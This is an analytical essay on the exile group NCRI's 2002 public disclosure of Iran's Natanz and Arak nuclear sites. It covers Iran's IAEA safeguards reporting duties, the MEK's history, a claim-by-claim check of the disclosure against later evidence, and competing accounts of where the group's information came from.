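# The 2002 exile disclosure of Natanz and Arak, the IAEA inquiry that followed, and what informants can add to verification

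## Iran's reporting duties in 2002 and the group that accused it

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, first saw Natanz in February 2003. By November Iran had acknowledged 18 years of work on centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

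Both sites were real, but keeping them secret did not necessarily break a rule, and nothing public in August 2002 showed that Iran had broken one. The accusation came from a movement that had an army in Iraq and was on the US list of terrorist organisations. The IAEA therefore had weak legal grounds for demanding answers, and few governments trusted the group prompting it to ask.

### What the two plants make

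Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and all uranium bombs depend on. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In a centrifuge plant, operators feed uranium hexafluoride (UF6) gas into fast-spinning cylinders. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 concentrate towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe the richer gas from machine to machine in linked groups called cascades.

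Uranium is low-enriched (LEU) if it contains less than 20% uranium-235 and highly enriched (HEU) at 20% or more. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains that centrifuges can make both LEU for power reactors and HEU, one of the two materials at the core of nuclear weapons. Inspectors cannot tell from the building alone which one a plant is making. They have to monitor what goes in, what comes out and how enriched it is, which they can do only at plants they know about.

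A heavy-water plant produces water in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. It makes no nuclear material. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor filled with it can run on natural, unenriched uranium. While the reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel turns into plutonium, the other weapons material. The owner must still separate that plutonium from the spent fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing. The Congressional Research Service judges that spent fuel from the reactor Iran later began building at Arak would have held plutonium well suited to weapons, though it knows of no evidence that Iran ever had a reprocessing plant.

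In August 2002 Iran had not announced a heavy-water reactor. It reportedly said at first that it meant to export the heavy water from Arak, and it told the IAEA about a reactor only in May 2003. The Arak plant was therefore worrying mainly because it suggested that a reactor would follow.

### What Iran had to report

Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, and Iran's safeguards agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974. The relevant details are in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), which Director General Mohamed ElBaradei sent that June to the Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the Agency.

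The agreement required Iran to report each change in its stock of uranium pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, including imports, losses and waste. Iran also had to give advance notice of imports above one effective kilogram, a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment. A large amount of natural uranium could fall below this threshold, since the IAEA counted 1.8 tonnes as only 0.13 effective kilograms. Iran later argued that it did not have to report imports below the threshold at all. The IAEA replied that the threshold applied only to advance notice, and that Iran had to report every such import.

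The agreement covered buildings because nuclear material would eventually enter them. Iran had to supply design information on a new facility "as early as possible" before that happened. Working rules called the Subsidiary Arrangements set the deadline, which from 1976 was 180 days before the material arrived. A state under this rule could spend years building a facility and installing machines without telling the IAEA.

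The Board had seen the weakness and asked for earlier notice in 1992. Iran kept to the old text for another decade. On 26 February 2003, four days after ElBaradei's visit to Natanz, it accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to provide information as soon as it decides to build. In 2007 Iran announced a return to the 180-day rule, and it relied on that announcement when it disclosed another enrichment plant, at Fordow, in 2009. The Congressional Research Service points out that the safeguards agreement does not allow a state to change these arrangements alone. The IAEA's legal adviser, asked about reactor designs Iran was withholding on the same grounds, called the refusal "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations but found it difficult to call that by itself a breach of the agreement. Iran applied modified Code 3.1 again from January 2016 until February 2021.

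The old rule, with its 180-day deadline, still applied to Natanz in August 2002. Iran told the IAEA in 2003 that a pilot plant there would start running in June of that year and that the much larger commercial plant would start taking in centrifuges in early 2005. On that timetable, design information for the pilot plant was due in December 2002, about four months after the exiles spoke, and for the commercial plant in mid-2004 at the earliest. Iran missed the December deadline. It declared both plants during ElBaradei's visit in February 2003 and sent preliminary design information in May. But the IAEA did not include late notice of Natanz when it listed Iran's reporting failures that June.

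The reporting duty is simpler for Arak. Heavy-water production plants are not nuclear facilities under this type of agreement, so Iran did not have to declare one at any stage. Nor did it have to declare a workshop that makes centrifuge parts. According to Squassoni (2003), in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, an earlier Congressional Research Service briefing, Iranian officials said publicly that the safeguards agreement did not oblige them to declare the heavy-water plant and that they had not tried to hide its construction. They argued much the same about enrichment.

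Iran's handling of a conversion plant at Esfahan is some evidence against the innocent reading. The plant was one of ten Iranian facilities, at Tehran, Bushehr and Esfahan, that the IAEA had under safeguards in September 2002. Plants of this type turn uranium concentrate into UF6, among other compounds. Iran had declared the plant in 2000, and it was still under construction in mid-2003, so Iran could give notice years ahead when it chose to. It had told the Agency about a plant to make centrifuge feed but had kept back the plant at Natanz that would use it.

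That is grounds for suspicion but not a violation, and on what was then known, neither building site was a proven breach. The breaches that the IAEA established in 2003 concerned uranium that Iran had imported, processed and used without reporting it. The sites mattered to that inquiry as clues, because a country building a centrifuge plant has very probably tested centrifuges, and if it tested them with uranium, it had to report the uranium to the IAEA.

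Clues of this kind were hard to follow up because Iran had no Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA developed this extra agreement after failing to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which came to light in 1991. A state that accepts it gives the Agency more information and lets inspectors into more places. Without it, the Agency had the authority to check that Iran held no undeclared material but few tools for doing so, and in practice its inspectors went where Iran had declared something. They could ask to go elsewhere, and no rule limits such requests to places that hold nuclear material, though IAEA member states disagree about how far the right of access extends when there may be none. Iran could also refuse. In February 2003 it at first turned down a request to visit and take samples at a Tehran workshop, arguing that only an Additional Protocol would oblige it to agree. Iran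 signed a protocol that December but never ratified it. It applied the protocol's terms until 2006, and again from 2016 to 2021 under its nuclear deal with six powers.

### The NCRI and the Mujahedin-e Khalq

The NCRI presents itself as a parliament in exile. The organisation behind it is the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), "the People's Holy Warriors", also called the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI). Jeremiah Goulka and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, traced the MEK's history for the US Defense Department in *The Mujahedin-e Khalq in Iraq* (2009). They write that radical students at Tehran University founded it in 1965 to overthrow the Shah by force, and that its creed mixed Marxism and Shia Islam. The US government holds the MEK responsible for killing three American army officers and three American contractors in Tehran in the 1970s. The MEK blames a breakaway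 faction, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Mujahadeen-e-Khalq (MEK)* notes that some analysts agree.

The MEK sided with Ayatollah Khomeini in the 1979 revolution, broke with him after he shut it out of power, and took up arms in June 1981. According to RAND, a bombing that month attributed to the MEK killed more than 70 members of the Iranian leadership, and the state then arrested and executed thousands of the group's members and supporters. Masoud Rajavi, who led the MEK, escaped to Paris with the ousted president, Abol-Hassan Banisadr, and there they formed the NCRI as an umbrella group for Khomeini's opponents. But Banisadr left in 1983, the main Kurdish party also left, and RAND describes what remained as a subsidiary of the MEK. The US State Department, in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Terrorism Report*, calls the NCRI a "political front".

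The MEK's move to Iraq ruined its reputation inside Iran. In 1986, during the Iran-Iraq war, its leadership accepted an invitation from Saddam Hussein, and some 7,000 members followed, roughly 80% of those in exile. Saddam gave them money, tanks and the use of land, and they gave him intelligence on Iran and fought beside his troops. In July 1988 Rajavi sent the whole force across the border, hoping to set off a popular uprising, but none came and the MEK lost more than 1,500 people. RAND reports that the MEK is also widely believed to have helped Saddam put down the Shia and Kurdish revolts of 1991, which the MEK denies. Iraqi support lasted until Saddam's government fell in April 2003, according to *No Exit*, a Human Rights Watch account of abuses in the group's camps. The organisation behind the August 2002 press conference therefore still relied on another government hostile to Iran at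 the time.

RAND also calls the MEK a cult. Former members and American officers who dealt with the group described compulsory divorce and celibacy, public confessions, confiscated identity papers and punishment for people who asked to leave. The MEK says that such critics are Iranian agents or their dupes. RAND accepts that some of Tehran's claims are probably false, but after interviews and visits to the main camp it found the MEK's denials not credible. RAND also found a long record of deception, which bears more directly on the group's reliability as a source. That record includes sham charities that raised money in the United States and Britain, and welfare benefits that the group fraudulently collected in Germany for members' children.

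The United States put the MEK on its list of foreign terrorist organisations on 8 October 1997. Supporters have always said that this was a favour to Iran's new and more moderate president, Mohammad Khatami, and one senior Clinton administration official told the *Los Angeles Times* so at the time. The State Department's stated reason was "the acts they commit, not who they act against". By the group's own count, which RAND cites, it carried out more than 350 attacks in 2000 and 2001, so a goodwill motive, if there was one, does not refute the case for listing it. In 1999 the department added "National Council of Resistance" as an alias, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Mojahedin-e-Khalq (MEK) or People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI)*. The NCRI's American branch kept working in Washington until the department listed it too in 2003.

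Britain removed the MEK from its list of terrorist organisations in 2008, followed by the European Union in 2009 and the United States on 28 September 2012 (Brew, 2012). A US appeals court had given the State Department until 1 October to decide. In a note reprinted by The Iran Primer, the department cited the MEK's public renunciation of violence, more than a decade without a confirmed attack, and the group's cooperation in closing its Iraqi base. The department said it still had "serious concerns" about the abuse of members, and an official told reporters that Washington did not regard the MEK as a viable democratic opposition.

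The group's aim has always been to bring down the Islamic Republic and govern in its place. Since 1993, the NCRI has called Rajavi's wife, Maryam, the "future president" of Iran. Publicity about a secret nuclear programme directly served the aim of taking power, and also helped the campaign to get off the terrorist list. In November 2002, three months after the press conference, 150 members of the US House of Representatives signed a letter asking for the MEK's removal from the list, though many later asked to withdraw their names. According to RAND, political support for the group revived after its nuclear disclosures of 2002 and 2003.

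Governments still had reason to listen to the MEK. It had kept an underground network in Iran after 1981 and had been offering Western governments intelligence on the regime since its Paris years. It also named specific places, which inspectors could visit without having to trust the group. Squassoni judged the exiles' record "mixed". In 1992, for example, the MEK had announced two secret nuclear sites that turned out to be the locations of abandoned French and Russian power-reactor projects. But she also thought that the exiles' disclosures had given the IAEA leverage to investigate. President George W. Bush, whose government still had the group on its terrorist list, went further in 2005, saying that Iran's programme had come out "because a dissident group pointed it out to the world".

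## Reading the disclosure claim by claim

Alireza Jafarzadeh, the NCRI's representative in the United States, gave the press conference on 14 August 2002, and the group published his text. According to the Arms Control Association, a State Department spokesman refused to comment that day because the accusations involved intelligence matters. People outside government therefore had to judge the claims from the text alone.

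Little more than a third of *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (Jafarzadeh, 2002) covers Natanz and Arak. Jafarzadeh also listed other nuclear sites and front companies, accused Iran of planning a bomb, and finished with a long passage on chemical and biological weapons.

A single sentence in a disclosure can hold several claims. Jafarzadeh said that Iran's atomic energy organisation had set up a front company called Kala-Electric to handle Natanz, with an office at 33 Fifteenth Street in Tehran. That sentence makes four claims: the company exists, the organisation controls it, it works for Natanz, and its office is at that address. An investigator could settle the first with a company register and the last by visiting the address, but would need purchase records or an insider to settle the other two. Even if the company exists, any one of the other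 three claims could be false while the rest are true.

Most of the later evidence comes from the IAEA. Its 2003 and 2004 reports covered the sites and companies, and its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2011) covered possible weapons work. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737* (2006) imposed sanctions over the programme, and its annex lists some of the companies and people Jafarzadeh named. His main claims compare with this evidence as follows.

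| Claim in August 2002 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iran is building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, 40 km south-east of Kashan | ElBaradei visited two centrifuge plants under construction there in February 2003 | Right |
| A desert-control project serves as cover | Later accounts attribute this to the exiles | Never settled |
| Two named firms began building Natanz in 2000 | The IAEA dates the start to 2001 | Date slightly early; firms never settled |
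| The builders will finish in three months, and equipment will follow | In February 2003 the pilot plant was nearly complete and held over 100 centrifuge casings; the main plant was unfinished | Roughly right for the pilot plant only |
| Natanz is a fuel production plant (in press reports, not in the text) | Both plants were for enrichment | Wrong |
| Kala-Electric is a front company of the atomic energy organisation and serves Natanz | The IAEA reported that the company belonged to the organisation and that its centrifuge work moved to Natanz | Right |
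| Dawood Agha-Jani heads the company and the Natanz project | The UN Security Council listed him in 2006 as head of the pilot plant | Probably right about Natanz, though perhaps not yet in August 2002 |
| Iran is building a heavy-water project near Arak | Iran confirmed the plant in February 2003 | Right |
| Work at Arak began in 1996 | The IAEA gave no start date in June 2003 | Never settled |
| Mesbah Energy is the front company for Arak | The UN Security Council listed it in 2006 as a provider for the Arak reactor | Right about the link to Arak |
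| Daryoush Sheibani runs Mesbah Energy | The UN Security Council named a different director in 2006 | Never settled |
| Saghand is a research centre | It is a uranium mine, which the IAEA visited in 2004 | Right place, wrong purpose |
| Iran has pursued a bomb since 1983 | The IAEA had no evidence of a weapons link in November 2003, but in 2011 it reported organised weapons-related work before the end of 2003 | Partly supported; date never settled |
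| Iran has hired three named scientists from Russia and Ukraine | No public confirmation | Never settled |
| Iran stores nerve gas and leads its region in biological weapons | Outside the IAEA's remit | Never settled |

### The purpose of Natanz

Jafarzadeh called Natanz a secret nuclear project but did not say what it was for, and the words "enrichment" and "centrifuge" appear nowhere in his text. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), published the next day, nevertheless described "a nuclear fuel production plant and research lab at Natanz", and CBS News repeated the description in December. Since the phrase is not in the published remarks, Jafarzadeh or a colleague probably used it in answering questions or in another handout. The National Council of Resistance of Iran still described Natanz as a site for producing nuclear fuel in *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian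 Regime* (2002), an expanded version dated 1 December, so the description was not a reporter's mistake.

"Fuel production" could loosely cover enrichment, since Iran later told the IAEA that Natanz would send its enriched uranium back to Esfahan, where other plants would turn it into fuel. But the phrase more naturally suggests fabrication, in which workers press uranium into pellets and load them into rods. A fabrication plant cannot enrich uranium, so it would have been much less alarming. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington took the exiles to mean fabrication, but in December 2002 it judged that unlikely and thought a centrifuge plant more probable.

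US officials raised the possibility of enrichment that same month, as Al Bawaba's *U.S. says Iran has secret program to develop nuclear weapons, Tehran denies* (2002) reported. The exiles first raised it in a published text on 20 February 2003, the day before ElBaradei arrived in Iran, in the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Iran's Clandestine Nuclear Projects* (2003). By then the idea had been public for about ten weeks, so the group does not count as an independent source for it.

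Later accounts often credit the group with more than it disclosed. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) credited it with exposing "the enrichment plant at Natanz and the heavy water reactor at Arak", and the Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* says the MEK announced both in August 2002. Jafarzadeh's text does not mention an enrichment plant at Natanz or a reactor at Arak. It describes a heavy-water project at Arak, which was correct. Anyone who judges the informant from these retellings will overrate what it knew, which is a good reason to keep the original wording with its date.

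The mistake about Natanz did little harm to the inquiry, because ElBaradei did not need to know what the underground halls were for to ask to see them. In September 2002 he asked Iran's vice-president whether the country was building a large underground "nuclear related facility" there. The NCRI did not mention underground halls in its own texts until December, another sign that the press learned more in August than the group published.

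### Kala-Electric

The company comes sixth among Jafarzadeh's seven points on Natanz. He left it out of his list of front companies later in the speech, and the NCRI added it only in December. Natanz is also missing from his list of active nuclear projects, which may mean the group had attached new material to an older text.

This small detail was very useful to inspectors. Natanz was still under construction, and sampling new halls that have never held uranium can't reveal past enrichment work. Sampling the premises of a company that had been supplying the project might. In February 2003 the IAEA raised Kalaye Electric's workshop with Iran, citing open-source information that enrichment work might have taken place there. Iran acknowledged that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, and in October it admitted testing centrifuges there with unreported uranium, which was a clear breach, unlike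 the construction at Natanz and Arak.

Jafarzadeh had claimed much less. He mentioned an office but no workshop, and he did not connect the company with centrifuges. He did give everyone a name to which they could link whatever else they learned. The IAEA referred only to "open sources", so it is unclear how much his speech, rather than later information, led the inspectors to the workshop.

Names are also useful to export officials, who may see a company's orders long before an inspector sees a plant. Jafarzadeh gave the street address of Mesbah Energy, the front company for Arak. Iran Watch's *Mesbah Energy Company* reports that in July 2003 a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, blocked a sale of liquid level gauges to the firm. Whether Jafarzadeh's speech contributed to the refusal is unknown.

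### Confirmation that may be an echo

The 2006 sanctions annex lists both companies and three of the people Jafarzadeh had named. But its drafters may have relied on him, directly or at second hand, which would make the annex weaker support for his claims than it appears. They listed the first company as "Kala-Electric", his spelling, and gave the IAEA's "Kalaye Electric" as an alias. They also spelled Dawood Agha-Jani's name exactly as he had, and gave Behnam Asgarpour, whom he had called "operational manager" at Arak, the same job title.

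Linzer (2006), in *Seeking Iran Intelligence, U.S. Tries Google*, a *Washington Post* story about the draft resolution, shows how this could have happened. The State Department had asked the CIA for the names of Iranians it could sanction. The CIA refused, citing its workload and the need to protect its sources. A junior diplomat then searched Google for terms such as "Iran and nuclear" and found more than 100 names. The department cut the list in half, and the CIA approved a handful. Lewis (2006), in *Your IC At Work …*, a blog post by an arms-control scholar, mocked the method but conceded that it had a logic, since governments can go after only people they can make a public case against.

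Copying is probably not the whole explanation. European officials told Linzer that their governments had produced nearly identical lists without relying on Google. The Council also named a different director of Mesbah Energy than Jafarzadeh did. And the UN Security Council's *1737 sanctions list* (2025) gives a birth date, birthplace and passport number for Agha-Jani, none of which came from the speech. Agha-Jani was very likely a real official at Natanz. Whether he was in charge in August 2002 is less clear, because the exiles contradicted themselves. In February 2003 they wrote that an engineer called Madani had run the project until five months earlier, followed by Aghajani and then by a man called Nobari. That would put Agha-Jani's appointment after the press conference. The same document gave the site's area as 11,000 hectares, down from 100,000 in the December version.

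The best confirmation came from sources with no reason to copy the exiles. Iran admitted what the Kalaye workshop had made. In October 2004 it also showed reporters around the heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran Watch's *Iran and Foreign Reporters Inspect the Arak Heavy Water Facility* (2004) calls the plant the Qatran complex, which fits the "Qatran Workshop" in Jafarzadeh's directions.

The Tehran address of Kala-Electric has weaker backing. Iran Watch also lists 33 Fifteenth Street, but two of its spellings of the avenue match those in the exiles' August and December texts, so the entry may have been copied from them. The desert-control story has even less support. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran nuclear update* (2003), for example, reports it as Jafarzadeh's claim.

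### Bomb plans, foreign scientists and other weapons

The claims near the end of the speech are larger and harder to check. Jafarzadeh said that Iran had run nuclear projects for military purposes since 1983 and would be able to carry out a test "in the next several years". As evidence of intent, he quoted someone at a closed session of the Supreme National Security Council as calling the bomb "the most important guarantor of our survival". The published text does not name the speaker or date the meeting, and nobody outside the room could check the quotation.

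Published evidence for the broad accusation has nevertheless grown. In November 2003 the IAEA had "no evidence" linking Iran's hidden activities to a weapons programme, but said that, given Iran's record of concealment, it would need time before it could conclude that the country's nuclear programme was peaceful. In 2006 Linzer described a secret Iranian military effort, known to American intelligence as Project 1-11, to design a system for carrying a nuclear warhead. In 2011 the IAEA reported information indicating that Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear explosive device, and that this work had formed a structured programme before the end of 2003.

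None of this confirms the quotation or the starting date of 1983, and no test followed in the next several years. The group's later forecasting was no better. In 2004, according to the Carnegie Endowment, it said that Iran was aiming to have a bomb by mid-2005, two years earlier than Israeli estimates, but Iran had no bomb by then.

Jafarzadeh also said that Iran had hired several Russian nuclear scientists, and he gave three names, one of them marked as Ukrainian. The IAEA did find that foreign scientists had worked at an Iranian laser enrichment laboratory until 1994, and that a clandestine supply network had sold Iran centrifuge drawings and parts. These findings do not confirm the three names, however, and he did not mention the network in the speech, although it mattered far more to Natanz.

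The claims about chemical and biological arms are the weakest as they stand. Jafarzadeh said "with certainty" that Iran had the highest production and storage of biological weapons in its part of the world. To know that, he would have needed a measure of several secret arsenals, and he offered none. The nuclear inspections can neither support nor refute this claim. But he also gave some details that could have been followed up. For instance, he said that a Hungarian manufacturer called Lampert had repaired equipment at a chemical weapons plant at Parchin, and the Hungarian authorities could have asked the company about it.

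### Scoring each claim

A single grade for the whole speech would have misled its readers. Marking it reliable because of Natanz would have lent weight to the claim about a biological arsenal, and marking it unreliable because of the MEK's history would have meant dismissing the useful information about Kala-Electric.

An inspectorate does better to record each claim separately, noting what would be visible if it were true and who could go and look. Confirming one claim should raise confidence in another only if the same kind of access would have produced both. Someone who knows which contractors are working on a site may well know which company handles its purchases, but hasn't necessarily heard what the Supreme National Security Council says in private.

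Names, addresses and dates should come first because they are easy to check. Detail alone does not show that a claim is true. The claim about the three scientists is as specific as the one about Kala-Electric. In its February 2003 text, the National Council of Resistance of Iran wrote that Iran had bought four nuclear warheads from Kazakhstan in the early 1990s. The number is precise, but the story has no public confirmation. Inspectors can expose a false address on their first visit, which damages the informant's reputation, but a false account of a secret meeting can go undetected for decades. Statements about intent may still help inspectors decide what to look for, but they should carry very little weight in a finding until other evidence supports them.

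This scoring also gives some evidence about where the speech's information came from. Jafarzadeh gave many details about roads, building firms, managers and even a quarrel between the atomic energy organisation and the Kashan governor's office, but almost nothing about what would go into the halls. A builder, a supplier or a provincial official might know exactly that much. So might a group that had received an account from an intelligence service with details deliberately removed.

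## Tracing where the exiles got their information

Writers who argue over who discovered Natanz usually mix up three questions: who knew of the site first, who told the IAEA about it, and who told the exiles. The answers may well differ, since American analysts could have noticed the excavation on satellite photographs and alerted the IAEA while a building contractor in Kashan independently told the MEK. Most of the published evidence concerns the first two questions, but writers on all sides use it to answer the third.

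### Who knew first

Mark Hibbs, a reporter for the trade newsletter *NuclearFuel*, gave the best early account of what governments knew. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis quotes his story of 23 December 2002 at length in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). Western officials told Hibbs that analysts at American intelligence agencies and national laboratories had been "hardening suspicions" for about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The analysts had worked from reconnaissance photographs and information about Iran's purchases. By this account, American suspicion began around the end of 2001, about eight months before the press conference. Hibbs did not name the officials, but they spoke soon after the events.

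Officials who said the same thing later had more at stake. In February 2004 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, defended his agency's record on Iraq in a speech, *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He called it "flat wrong" to say that reports from the Iranian opposition "last year" had surprised American intelligence (Tenet, 2004). He is the best-placed named witness, since he would have seen the intelligence himself, but he was also answering a critic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*, the speech was a hurried response to David Kay, who had led the hunt for weapons in Iraq and had told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong". Kay had also said that revelations about Iran had caught the CIA by surprise. He was unimpressed by the speech, and said that whenever the CIA gets into trouble it claims to know things its critics don't.

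Tenet said he could not go into detail. He referred to "last year", which was 2003, when the exiles made further disclosures, but they had named Natanz and Arak in 2002. He was probably speaking loosely, but read literally, his denial does not cover the August press conference. Newsweek's version, which Lewis also quotes, is broader. In May 2005 current and former national-security officials told the magazine that American policymakers had received all the MEK's major revelations in classified reports, from other sources, before the group made them public. Those officials had the same interest as Tenet in showing that a group of exiles had not obtained the information first.

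Some of the evidence for early American knowledge concerns Iran's programme in general rather than Natanz specifically. Lewis cites Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, which says that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, in the 1990s. Tinner could have told Washington that Iran was a customer without knowing where Iran would install what it bought. The Clinton administration's efforts to stop foreign companies from helping with the conversion plant at Esfahan are also evidence of knowledge about the programme, but not about Natanz. David Albright, the physicist who runs ISIS, recalled in FDD's *Assessing the U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* (2025) that his institute had been looking for a centrifuge plant for a couple of years before it identified Natanz as one. Many people already expected to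 find such a plant, so the valuable information was its location.

Israel also claims to have found Natanz first. Porter (2008), in *The Vanishing Laptop Scoop*, quotes Yossi Melman and Meir Javedanfar, who published a book on Iran's nuclear programme in 2007. "Very senior" Israeli intelligence officials had told them in late 2006 that Israel knew about Natanz a full year before the press conference. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, in The New York Times' *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (2012), dated the discovery to 2002 and credited American, British and Israeli services jointly. These dates are hard to reconcile. The IAEA put the start of construction in 2001, so the earlier date would mean that Israel had found the site within months of work beginning. That is possible if Israel had a source on the project, and the officials told Melman and Javedanfar that they had kept quiet to protect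 their sources.

It is therefore still unclear whether Israel or the United States was first, but there is good evidence that at least one of them suspected Natanz before 14 August 2002. A speaker from ISIS said in September 2003, in the Washington Institute's *The Iranian Nuclear Threat and U.S. Policy (Part I)* (2003), that intelligence agencies had known of some of the secret sites "long before" the exiles spoke, and that the American and Israeli governments had been "surprisingly quiet" about them. The speaker did not say how ISIS knew this.

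### Who told the IAEA

The officials Hibbs cited said that about six months earlier the IAEA had received "a limited amount of crucial information" from the American findings, including the exact coordinates of both sites. Lewis describes this as a briefing on "the purpose and location" of Natanz. The passage he quotes mentions the coordinates but does not make clear whether the Americans also told the Agency they suspected enrichment.

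Counting back six months from Hibbs's story gives late June 2002. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, put the briefing "nearly 3 months" before the press conference, or in the second half of May. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, writes that the exiles spoke only "a few weeks" after the briefing. The disagreement is small, since "about six months" can easily mean seven and there may have been more than one meeting. All three versions put the briefing before the press conference.

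The three accounts are not independent, however. Lewis relies on Hibbs. Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department in 2002 and was in a position to know the date first-hand, yet he and Nima Gerami wrote that the briefing "reportedly" took place. They may have been relying on the press, or Goldschmidt may not have been free to confirm it. The most useful confirmation came from ElBaradei, who according to Lewis gave the Associated Press the same six-month figure in December 2002. He headed the organisation that received the information, and he spoke soon afterwards. He had a reason to show that the exiles had not caught the Agency unawares, but his answer also exposed the Agency to an awkward question about what it had been doing since the summer, which makes it more believable.

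Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said in 2003 that the IAEA was learning about Iran's programme "as a result of information that intelligence made available", as Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported. Like Tenet, he was crediting his own government. Still, there is good evidence that the United States gave the IAEA the locations before the exiles published them, and nobody seems to have offered a rival account. Gerami and Goldschmidt note that several member states had already been briefing the Agency since the early 1990s about possible undeclared work in Iran.

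The NCRI can still claim to have made the sites public. Some of the dispute is over wording. In a 2007 press release, the group declared that the "Iranian Resistance" had "first revealed" Iran's enrichment, and Lewis replied that it had not discovered Natanz. Both can be right about the location, since the Americans had told the IAEA in private and the exiles told reporters. The enrichment claim is harder to support, because the August 2002 text never mentioned enrichment. Lewis credits Corey Hinderstein of ISIS with first publicly identifying Natanz as a centrifuge plant, on CNN in December 2002.

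### The NCRI's account of its sources

The NCRI says the MEK's own network inside Iran found the sites. It has explained other disclosures the same way for years. When it announced an underground nuclear site near the town of Damavand in July 2013, it credited "50 sources in various parts of the regime", according to The Iran Primer's *Secret Nuclear Facility*. Tehran called the story a lie. The NCRI's notice for a January press conference, *NCRI to Reveal New Information on Iran Regime's Terror Network* (2026), credits "the MEK network within Iran", including people inside the regime.

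Outsiders cannot check this explanation, and the group would have reason to give it even if it were false. The Christian Science Monitor's *One-on-one with Iran's opposition*, from 2007, reports that the NCRI and the MEK both claim substantial underground support in Iran. Having informants inside the state would support that claim, while admitting to a foreign source would support Tehran's charge that the group works for Iran's enemies. But real informants would need protection, so the group's failure to produce names or documents does not show that its explanation is false.

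The best argument for the NCRI's version is the local knowledge in the August text. It is hard to see why a foreign service would pass on the quarrel with the Kashan governor's office, for instance. The group also kept adding details and contradicting its earlier ones over the next six months. That looks more like a series of reports from people on the ground than a single handover from a foreign service, though a service could have handed over material more than once.

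John Negroponte gave the account some official support. He told the American broadcaster PBS in 2007 that Iran had made its enrichment work public only after "sources inside of Iran who are opposed to the regime" had revealed it. Negroponte became director of national intelligence in April 2005, so he could have seen the files. But he did not hold that post in 2002 and may just have been repeating the widely known version. Lewis called his statement an "offhand remark".

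Other former officials doubted that the MEK had the means. Wayne White, a former deputy director for the Near East in the State Department's intelligence office, told Porter he found it "very hard to believe" that Iran had not rooted the group's supporters out of its bureaucracy. A retired four-star general told the journalist Seymour Hersh that the MEK had been "a total joke" and had since become "a real network inside Iran", in part because of American training in Nevada. That training began in 2005, according to Hersh's report, which Sahimi (2012) summarises in *Media Watch*. If the general was right, the MEK had no such network in 2002.

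Both men were judging the group's general strength, and neither claimed to know where the Natanz information had come from. White based his judgment on how thoroughly Iran hunts its opponents. The general, whom Hersh did not name, was talking mainly about the group's ability to carry out operations. One talkative engineer or supplier could have provided much of what the exiles published in August, without being an MEK supporter or a civil servant.

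The group's later record is also relevant. Porter quotes a senior IAEA official who told the *Los Angeles Times* in February 2007 that "pretty much all the intelligence that has come to us" since 2002 had proved wrong. Porter takes this to refer to MEK material that the CIA had passed on. If he is right, it is unclear why a network that could find Natanz found so little afterwards. But the official was describing intelligence from all sources, and one good contact who later moved away or stopped providing information would also explain why the group succeeded only once.

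The NCRI's account is quite possible, but there is little to support it beyond the word of an interested party and the kind of detail in the August text.

### A leak from Washington

Lewis gave a different account in 2006. He wrote that "someone leaked that information" to the NCRI at about the time the United States briefed the IAEA, and that the NCRI then released it second-hand and "got the details wrong". He does not say who leaked it. His case depends on the facts that the Americans knew first and that the exiles were mistaken about the purpose of Natanz, but neither is enough to show that the NCRI's information came from a leak.

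American knowledge in early 2002 made a leak from Washington possible, but does not show that one occurred. Lewis himself stresses that Iran had dug "two MASSIVE HOLES" near Natanz. Satellites can photograph holes of that size, and lorry drivers, labourers and nearby villagers can see them too, so it would not be much of a coincidence if the Americans and the exiles had discovered the site independently.

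The mistake about the plant's purpose also does little to identify the source. A builder would have had to guess what the halls were for, and "fuel production" is a sensible guess. If an official described the plant to a go-between who knew no physics, the go-between could easily have changed "enrichment" to "fuel". An intelligence service might have withheld the purpose deliberately, because stating it would have shown Iran how much the service knew. The error is about equally likely in all these cases, so it is not evidence for any one of them. It may count slightly against the leak theory, since American analysts already suspected enrichment, and an official who wanted to cause alarm would have had to leave that out.

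A better argument for a government source is that the exiles had the same kind of information as the Americans. The officials Hibbs cited said that the American case combined photographs of the sites with procurement data. The August text combined the locations of the sites with the names and addresses of purchasing companies. An intelligence service that tracked Iran's purchases would have had a list of these companies. An Iranian supplier might have had one too, but probably not for both projects.

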